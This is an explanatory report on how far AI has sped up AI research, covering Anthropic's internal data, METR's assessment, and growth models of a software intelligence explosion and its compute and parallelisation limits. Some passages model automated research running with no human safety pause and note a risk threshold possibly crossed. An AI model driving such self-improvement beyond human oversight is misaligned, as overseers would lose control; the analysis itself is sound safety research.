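Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says the second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

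Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wrote a post about what the eightfold increase might mean for the speed of research. A commenter on the post considered a simple case in which coding takes half of everyone's time and each research result needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding took no time, the staff could produce only twice as many results, and so only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code would mean that engineers now write much more of it for each result, probably including a lot that was not worth writing before.

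In one of Anthropic's own examples, from April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

A similar gap appears among programmers in general. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Successive generations of AI tools together led developers to save 180% more code changes but publish only about 30% more software releases.

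Epoch AI looked for the same effect at OpenAI, using the public code of its programming agent Codex. The study, by Jaeho Lee and Kwa, covered 41 core contributors. Three AI models read each piece of work they had merged and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Lee and Kwa then added up the estimates for each person on each day. The daily total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

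The earlier figure is uncertain because it is based on only 101 working days, about two of which passed the threshold. The next two quarters had far more data and shares of 1% or less, so the rise to 8% probably happened mostly in 2026. The estimates are also rough, since the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest on a typical piece of work. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something simpler.

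Controlled experiments could give a clearer answer, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) reports that between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer on their tasks when they used AI tools. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These may be the developers AI helps most, so METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the results probably understate the benefit.

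### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

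Anthropic reported these figures itself, based on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes. If the tasks that Claude leads once took 26% of researchers' time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35 times. Claude's help with other tasks would increase that, while time spent supervising Claude would reduce it.

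Staff surveys give much higher figures. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 research staff reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model put the gain at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The October figure came from informal Slack polls, and METR considered it very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had objected to Anthropic's use of such a survey in a risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

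Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, Amdahl's law implies that speeding up 55% of the work by that factor would only double the company's overall pace.

The best evidence on that overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, Anthropic gave a METR team access to data on training compute, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and the team interviewed about 15 employees. Scores on the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

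The estimated speedup depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR raised itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

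METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Taken at face value, this means AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, which a factor of 1.7 does not strictly contradict. Still, METR concluded that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

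Some sceptics think Anthropic's recent gains came from a larger training run rather than from AI-written code. Several of the company's charts, including the one for code per engineer, jump when Mythos Preview arrives, and that model was probably much larger than its predecessors. If the larger training run produced a better model, which then wrote more code, the extra code is a result of the progress and we can learn little from it about the cause. Even writing code ten times as fast would not make the data centres needed for larger training runs open any sooner.

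This is a good reason not to treat the code figures as proof of a feedback loop, but it fits the later evidence less well. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic also finished training three more unreleased models between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit an unchanged trend with a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that the internal models do not. Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 times.

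Larger training runs could still account for much of Anthropic's progress. METR ruled out only that compute had begun to grow faster, and steady growth would have kept improving models at the old rate. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR takes no payment for its assessments, so they are more credible than a company's own claims, but readers still have to rely on its judgement. There is also little to compare METR's assessments with. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

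Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or better algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times over 11 weeks as Anthropic gave it more detail.

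## Could better software alone make progress accelerate without limit?

People still direct the research at Anthropic, so even doubling its pace only speeds up human-led work. Suppose instead that AI did all the research at a company that could get no more chips. Each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more copies of the AI, and those copies would look for the next gain. But the next gain would probably be harder to find, so progress would keep accelerating only if the number of copies grew faster than the difficulty of finding gains.

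Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Its efficiency doubles after two papers, so the same chips can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling.

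If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. All of them together take 8 months, so in theory the AI becomes infinitely efficient by then. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before, which would keep the pace constant.

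### The growth model

Most researchers who study this question use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology in general:

**growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)**

A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and reflects the fact that researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5 times as fast.
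- β (beta) is above 0 and reflects the fact that ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve only about 70% of their earlier percentage growth once efficiency has doubled.

With a fixed number of human researchers, this equation can't produce an explosion, because percentage growth falls as A rises. Companies have kept software progress going partly by hiring more people. The equation changes when AI does the research:

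1. The amount of AI labour depends on the company's compute C and on how efficiently the software uses it, so L = C × A.
2. Putting this into the equation gives: growth of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).
3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate: δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).
4. With C fixed, the growth rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

The usual way to state this condition is with a single number, the returns to software research:

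**r = λ ÷ β**

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before, with the time multiplied by 2^(β − λ) at each step.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the last. The infinite series of doublings then takes a total of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 45 months, at which point the model gives an infinite result. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last, so progress gradually slows.

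| Total gain in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 22 months | 30 months | 42 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 34 months | 60 months | 125 months |
| 1,000,000,000-fold | 39 months | 90 months | 293 months |

The first thousandfold gain takes about as long whether r is slightly above 1 or slightly below. Even with r slightly below 1, where progress slows down, the gain takes three and a half years with no new chips. The difference becomes very large only later, when the model is least likely to be accurate.

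Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, whereas here r always means λ ÷ β. Ord's exponent is 1.1 in the first example above and 0.9 in the second. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ ÷ β does, so both measures lead to the same conclusion, but their values can't be compared directly.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 97% as long as the last, and the model would take about 88 months to diverge.

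Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. The usual claim is that the curve might fit well for a while, until some factor left out of the model becomes dominant.

### More researchers or better ones

In step 1, a better AI only means more AI labour. If A doubles, the company can run twice as many copies, each as clever as before. Ord therefore says that the model describes a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because an AI would presumably use its research to become more intelligent as well as to run more copies.

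This model leaves out the case of the AI that changes its intelligence from 100 to 1,000, where the chips run no more copies than before but each copy becomes far better. The model can only approximate this change as a sudden rise in the amount of research each copy does. If that amount rises tenfold without using more computing power and λ is 0.6, progress becomes 10^0.6 ≈ 4 times as fast, so the model diverges after 11 months instead of 45. If λ is 0.4, progress becomes 2.5 times as fast and then slows down as it would have anyway.

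Changing the number would therefore speed up everything that followed, but whether progress accelerates would still depend on r. The thought experiment's fifth premise, that each gain makes the next one easier, is a claim about r, and a large first gain is no evidence for it.

The calculation may understate the effect of greater intelligence. The factor λ reduces the tenfold gain because extra researchers duplicate each other's work, which a single cleverer researcher would not do. More importantly, a cleverer AI might have ideas that no number of ordinary copies would reach.

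Eth and Davidson try to include such improvements by converting them into copies. If a more capable AI speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count the improvement as one doubling of software. This lets them use the same equation, but it assumes that enough copies could always replace a better mind. Garry Kasparov's win against 50,000 chess players is one reason to doubt this.

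### Is r above 1?

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because the same relationship should hold for human researchers. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates,

**r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort**

For example, one survey of many kinds of algorithm found that the typical one improved by 28% a year on large problems. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Eth and Davidson divide 28% by 7% to get an r of about 4, but warn readers to be especially cautious about this estimate.

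They give more weight to an analysis by Epoch AI of image recognition, which used the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort. Epoch AI also studied several other areas:

| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

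Most of these figures are above 1, but none is for language models. Unpublished work at Epoch AI suggested that r was at least as high for them. The image-recognition estimate also concerns the compute needed to train a network, while the number of copies a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of effort, because it ignores changes in how good they are.

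Eth and Davidson think the true figure is higher, because these studies leave out post-training and improvements in what models can do. Their best guess is between 1 and 4, which they then lower to between 0.5 and 2 because the AI in their scenario, unlike past researchers, would not have a growing supply of hardware.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, goes through the adjustments one at a time. It starts with the image-recognition figure:

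| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which new methods work | 1.7 |
| Researchers find the easier improvements before 2030 | 1.2 |

Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it is above 1. Their r also includes the share of progress that comes from thinking rather than from experiments, which they estimate at half.

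For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the efficiency of training is worth two doublings in the number of copies, because a company can use the saving to train a better model. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Without this adjustment, the same calculation would give about 0.6, and progress would slow down after the first boost. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on the estimated value of better models, which is the part that the basic equation handles worst.

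Anson Ho proposed two further corrections in Epoch AI's newsletter, one that would raise r and one that would lower it. First, the usual estimates of r assume that software progress multiplies efficiency by about 3 a year, while Ho now thinks it is closer to 10. He expects this to raise r several-fold. But going from 3 to 10 would by itself only roughly double r, because r compares growth rates, which depend on the logarithm of the yearly gain.

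Second, much of the measured progress may have come from using a few old innovations in ever larger training runs. If so, many of the gains attributed to research came from hardware, and the estimates of r are too high. At a fixed scale, a doubling time of 13 months instead of 7 would cut r by nearly half. On these rough figures, the two corrections almost cancel.

Ho is right that no existing model's equations explicitly treat the growth of training runs as a source of software progress, but the fifth row of the table already roughly allows for it. Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 9/16 because efficiency had doubled every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of performance, compared with every 9 months by the usual method. Applying Ho's second correction in full to their final figure would therefore partly double-count this effect.

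Ho came to think a software intelligence explosion less likely than he had before, though far from impossible. He gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. Like Christiano, he suspects that if large gains that need no extra hardware were easy to find, developers would already have found more of them. Better training data might be an exception, since its benefits may depend less on scale. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more pessimistic and puts the returns below 1 after accounting for the compute that experiments need.

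### How much progress in one year?

Davidson and Houlden also used their estimates to make a forecast. They imagine that an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's compute then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. They ran many simulations, varying the uncertain quantities, of which three matter most.

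The first quantity is the immediate speed-up. Replacing the staff gives the company 900 times as much thinking, but progress speeds up by far less, because the systems duplicate some work and still have to wait for experiments. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers who were asked about this gave estimates from 2 to 20 times for AI progress as a whole. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 times for software progress, with a median of 8. The second quantity is r.

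The third is the distance to the best possible software. They assume that the first AI able to do all the research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. They allow two to six orders of magnitude for catching up with the brain and add four to ten more for surpassing it. There is room to surpass it because, for example, a researcher spends only part of the day studying anything relevant, and a brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but learns from only about 10⁹ moments of experience. By the Chinchilla formula, that is far too little data for a network that size.

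The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. This is probably the weakest of the three estimates. Davidson and Houlden call it a massive uncertainty, and the largest gain in training efficiency they could find in Epoch AI's data was two orders of magnitude.

The limit would slow progress long before the software reached it, because r is assumed to fall steadily to zero along the way. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. With 11 orders of magnitude of improvement available, progress would accelerate for only about the first two and then slow down.

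| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software improvements.

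The yearly forecasts depend little on acceleration. Fitting six years of software progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. If the pace stayed constant after the immediate speed-up, the assumed range of 2 to 32 times would give a 60% chance of this and a 17% chance of ten years of progress in one year. Both figures are close to the published forecasts, so a reader who doubts that r is above 1 could still largely accept those forecasts.

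Acceleration matters more for short bursts of progress. If the pace were constant, the chance of fitting three years of progress into four months would be about 20% instead of 40%, and fitting ten years into four months would be impossible.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They suspect it overestimates the jump, because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easier improvements. The model also leaves out any advance that replaces current methods. They think thirty years of progress in one year would almost certainly need such an advance.

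### A loop that takes time

A model has to finish training before it can do any research. The growth equation leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next one. Ord shows that the delay changes what is mathematically possible.

Suppose that a system starts with an ability of 1 and in each generation gains the square of its current ability. If the gains accrue continuously, ability becomes infinite within a single generation time. If they arrive in steps, ability rises from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but ability never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

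In this model, ability can become infinite by a finite date only if infinitely many generations fit into a limited time. Each generation must therefore be shorter than the last, and their lengths must shrink towards zero fast enough that the total stays finite. If the generations last 1 year, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, they all fit into two years. If they last 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit, so ability remains finite at every date. The size of the gain in each generation hardly matters, as long as the gains add up without limit.

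In a continuous model, growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Suppose A grows at a rate of A × ln A. Starting from 2, A reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every later date. Growth like this might happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the group grew. Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this kind of growth because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. It is a narrow special case when growth is smooth, but Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once the steps take time.

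Eth and Davidson had considered the training delay and thought it would probably postpone an explosion rather than prevent one. If better methods make training 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to cut the training run to a third of its length and the rest to train a model with ten times the effective compute. In one version of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden used some of the progress to shorten training runs, and their main conclusion still held. Ord agrees that generations could become much shorter but thinks their length is very unlikely to approach zero.

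A minimum generation time would still allow enormous growth. In the earlier example, r is 1.2 and the first doubling lasts three months. Suppose that each generation doubles efficiency but none can take less than a month. The generations stop getting shorter after about 30 months and 16 doublings, and efficiency then doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year. At 45 months, when the original model would have diverged, efficiency would be about two billion times its starting level. The limits on software would probably matter more by then than whether growth was very fast or infinite.

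Ord expects growth to roughly start at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortens each generation, continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. He adds that progress could be dangerous even without accelerating. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, a company would make a decade of progress every year.

### Dividing the work among millions

The growth equation also assumes that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. If λ is 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. They would do a year's work in a little over two hours, which is less time than most experiments take.

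Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this assumption is implausible. Unlike a second identical factory, which can double the output of goods, a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds nothing. Extra researchers help only if a company can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

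Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds another quantity to the model. Parallelisation technology is his term for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Progress depends on either the number of researchers or this technology, whichever is scarcer. There are then three possible outcomes:

- If the technology for dividing work improves at least as fast as the supply of AI labour grows, the standard model still holds.
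- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the software itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion with fixed hardware, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

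Trammell sees two main obstacles to dividing up AI research. Some calculations have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner. The AI researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI might be much better at this than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But that would be a single large improvement, and if the workforce kept doubling, the difficulty of coordinating it would eventually outweigh that improvement.

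Trammell thinks automated research would probably still cause an explosion. He argues that a lack of people and equipment usually held past researchers back, rather than the difficulty of dividing the work. His limit also applies mainly to growth in the number of copies. If each copy became more intelligent or developed better research judgement, a company could make faster progress without having to coordinate more of them. A more varied workforce would help too. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

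Hardly anyone has measured how well AI research can be divided. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much they achieve in a fixed time. That would show when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination lets more agents contribute before that happens.

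### Is the feedback already strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, including Trammell, examines how close AI companies are to the threshold today. It looks for what it calls a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up with no growth in human labour or compute. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because ideas might become harder to find too quickly.

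The paper measures each link in the feedback loop by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better software can affect the pace of further improvement in two ways. It may directly make new improvements easier or harder to find, and it also makes AI more capable, which speeds up research. The strength of the second route is the product of its two links. Acceleration sustains itself if

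**direct effect + (effect of software on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1**

In the simple growth model, the direct effect is 1 − β and the product is λ, so this is the same test as before. The longer version is useful because researchers can measure each link separately, and any link may weaken if people, data or compute run short.

Cunningham and his co-authors estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Judging by how much AI engineers say AI helps them, the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive each year, compared with about 7 times at 15%.

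The estimate of 9% may be too high, because staff surveys at Anthropic gave much larger speed-ups than METR found in the company's overall pace. But the authors see signs that the effect of each point has been growing, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. They add that an acceleration might be limited to tasks such as optimising code and not extend to the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy.

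In July, METR (2026) published a note in which Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill called the paper's calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They were least sure how much an increase in capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They listed several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Crossing the threshold would not show how long the acceleration would last. Suppose a company saw some measure of intelligence grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, Ord calculates, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. It would not become infinite at any finite time, whereas a rising growth rate does lead to infinity in the simple growth model. He suggests that AI companies should have to report how long each generation takes.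 Cunningham and his co-authors would also like companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they split research spending between people and compute, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

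## Would a shortage of compute for experiments hold progress back?

The simple growth model includes only research labour, but AI researchers also need chips to try out their ideas. A company with a fixed stock of chips could run a million AI researchers but not a million times as many experiments. If the number of experiments limited progress, most of those researchers would have little to do. People who study the question call this limit a compute bottleneck.

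### Why researchers test ideas at scale

Many ideas that improve small models don't help large ones, or make them worse when combined with existing methods. AI companies therefore test a new method at close to the size they care about before relying on it. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post about how much automation would speed up AI research, guessed that most tests use at least a hundredth of the compute of the final training run. The commenter had never worked at a leading AI company and had no figures to support this.

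If it is right, testing one idea for a model like Grok 4 takes about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster as large as Colossus 2 could finish about ten such tests a day, no matter how many AI researchers had ideas to test.

Another commenter thought that researchers could not have tested some ideas, including reasoning training and tool use, on models as weak as GPT-2.

### How economists describe a bottleneck

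Economists often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) to describe how well one input can replace another. For AI research it looks like this:

**speed of progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

K is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, both measured relative to today. The weight α reflects how much compute matters, and ρ (rho) determines how well labour and compute replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), comes directly from ρ:

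**σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)**

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company can keep speeding up by adding only one of them. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits how fast the company can go. In a bakery with one oven, for example, extra bakers help only until the oven is full.

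To find the ceiling, keep compute at its present level, so that K = 1, and give the two inputs equal weight. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows, which leaves

**greatest possible speed-up = (1/2)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)**

With unlimited researchers, progress could be at most 2 times as fast as today if ρ is −1, 4 times if it is −0.5, and 32 times if it is −0.2.

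| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3× | 3.8× | 4.0× | 4× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | No limit |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson used this formula to reconstruct an argument from Epoch AI. One study of American manufacturing put σ at 0.7. If AI research were similar, progress could never exceed about 6 times today's pace without more chips, and it would slow down again as ideas became harder to find. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply ceilings between 2 and about 100 times today's pace.

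The elasticity also changes the condition for an explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds experiments to the usual growth equation. If σ is above 1, progress still accelerates when the return r is above 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute allows an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a fixed staff of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

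### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, training compute and the rental price of chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could check how far the companies shifted from people to chips.

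In the first version of their analysis, they estimated σ at 2.58. Companies had responded to cheaper compute by using far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and labor can easily replace each other.

The second version counted experiments instead of raw compute. It assumed that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, so their number depends on a ratio:

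**number of near-frontier experiments ∝ research compute ÷ training compute**

The estimate of σ was now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of experiments rose with them.

The two versions disagree because a calculation became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at, say, 1% of full size rose faster than wages. Over the same years, a growing share of research spending went on compute. That probably means companies were using compute to replace something else if it was getting cheaper, but that they couldn't do without it if it was getting more expensive.

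The data can't show which description is right, mainly because AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect their estimates, but a change in it over time would. The assumption is most damaging to the second version, because a constant fraction means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which makes it hard to estimate how well people can replace experiments.

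Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, accounting for training compute should not have changed the answer, but it did. This would normally count against the first version, but they had calculated research compute from training compute, so the change may come from how they built the data.

Their results held up in several checks. Using only DeepMind, which had the best wage data, gave 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, although the estimate is now below 1 instead of above it. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 would still allow progress to become about 300 times as fast, so the ceiling might not matter for a long time.

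*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

### Reasons to expect a weak bottleneck

Davidson thinks estimates from the rest of the economy exaggerate the problem for AI research. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied about twofold, whereas automated research would change it by many orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but the real ceiling on progress could be either higher or lower than they imply.

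Economists also find higher values of σ over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson expects very fast AI researchers to make this adjustment in days or weeks. They might plan that quickly, but they would probably need experiments to find out which new methods worked, and faster thinking doesn't make an experiment finish sooner.

The economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. But one commenter on *Slow corporations* argued that people learn which experiments are worth running mostly by running experiments, so skill at choosing experiments may depend on compute.

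Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at any given level of capability with the same chips. The usual reply is that researchers need near-frontier experiments, and better software doesn't increase how many of those a company can run. A company with enough chips for a hundred test runs at 1% of full size still has enough for only a hundred after its algorithms improve.

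Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller tests. He adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for a decade. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments now, yet software progress has not slowed. This is probably his best evidence against the second version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis. It is weaker for individual companies, since a company that raised its total compute budget along with the size of its models could have kept running just as many near-frontier tests.

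He also finds the ceilings implausibly low. He expects trillions of superintelligent researchers to make progress at least 10 times as fast, and probably more than 30 times, because they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and speed up every piece of code. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This range is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower ceiling.

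Davidson argues that developers need only one route to better AI that avoids large experiments, such as better data, better scaffolding or cleverly designed small tests. A shortage of compute would have to block all of these routes to hold progress back. But some of the routes that need the least compute, such as better scaffolding, may also be the first to stop producing gains.

Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. Judging by the table, limited compute might start to hold progress back a little sooner than he implies. With 1,000 times as much labour, progress is 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware, a range that includes Anson Ho's estimate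 of 15%.

### What past innovations needed

The history of AI should give some idea of whether small experiments are enough. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter, sorts past innovations into two groups. Compute-independent innovations help both small and larger models, while compute-dependent innovations show little or no benefit until a developer uses a lot of compute.

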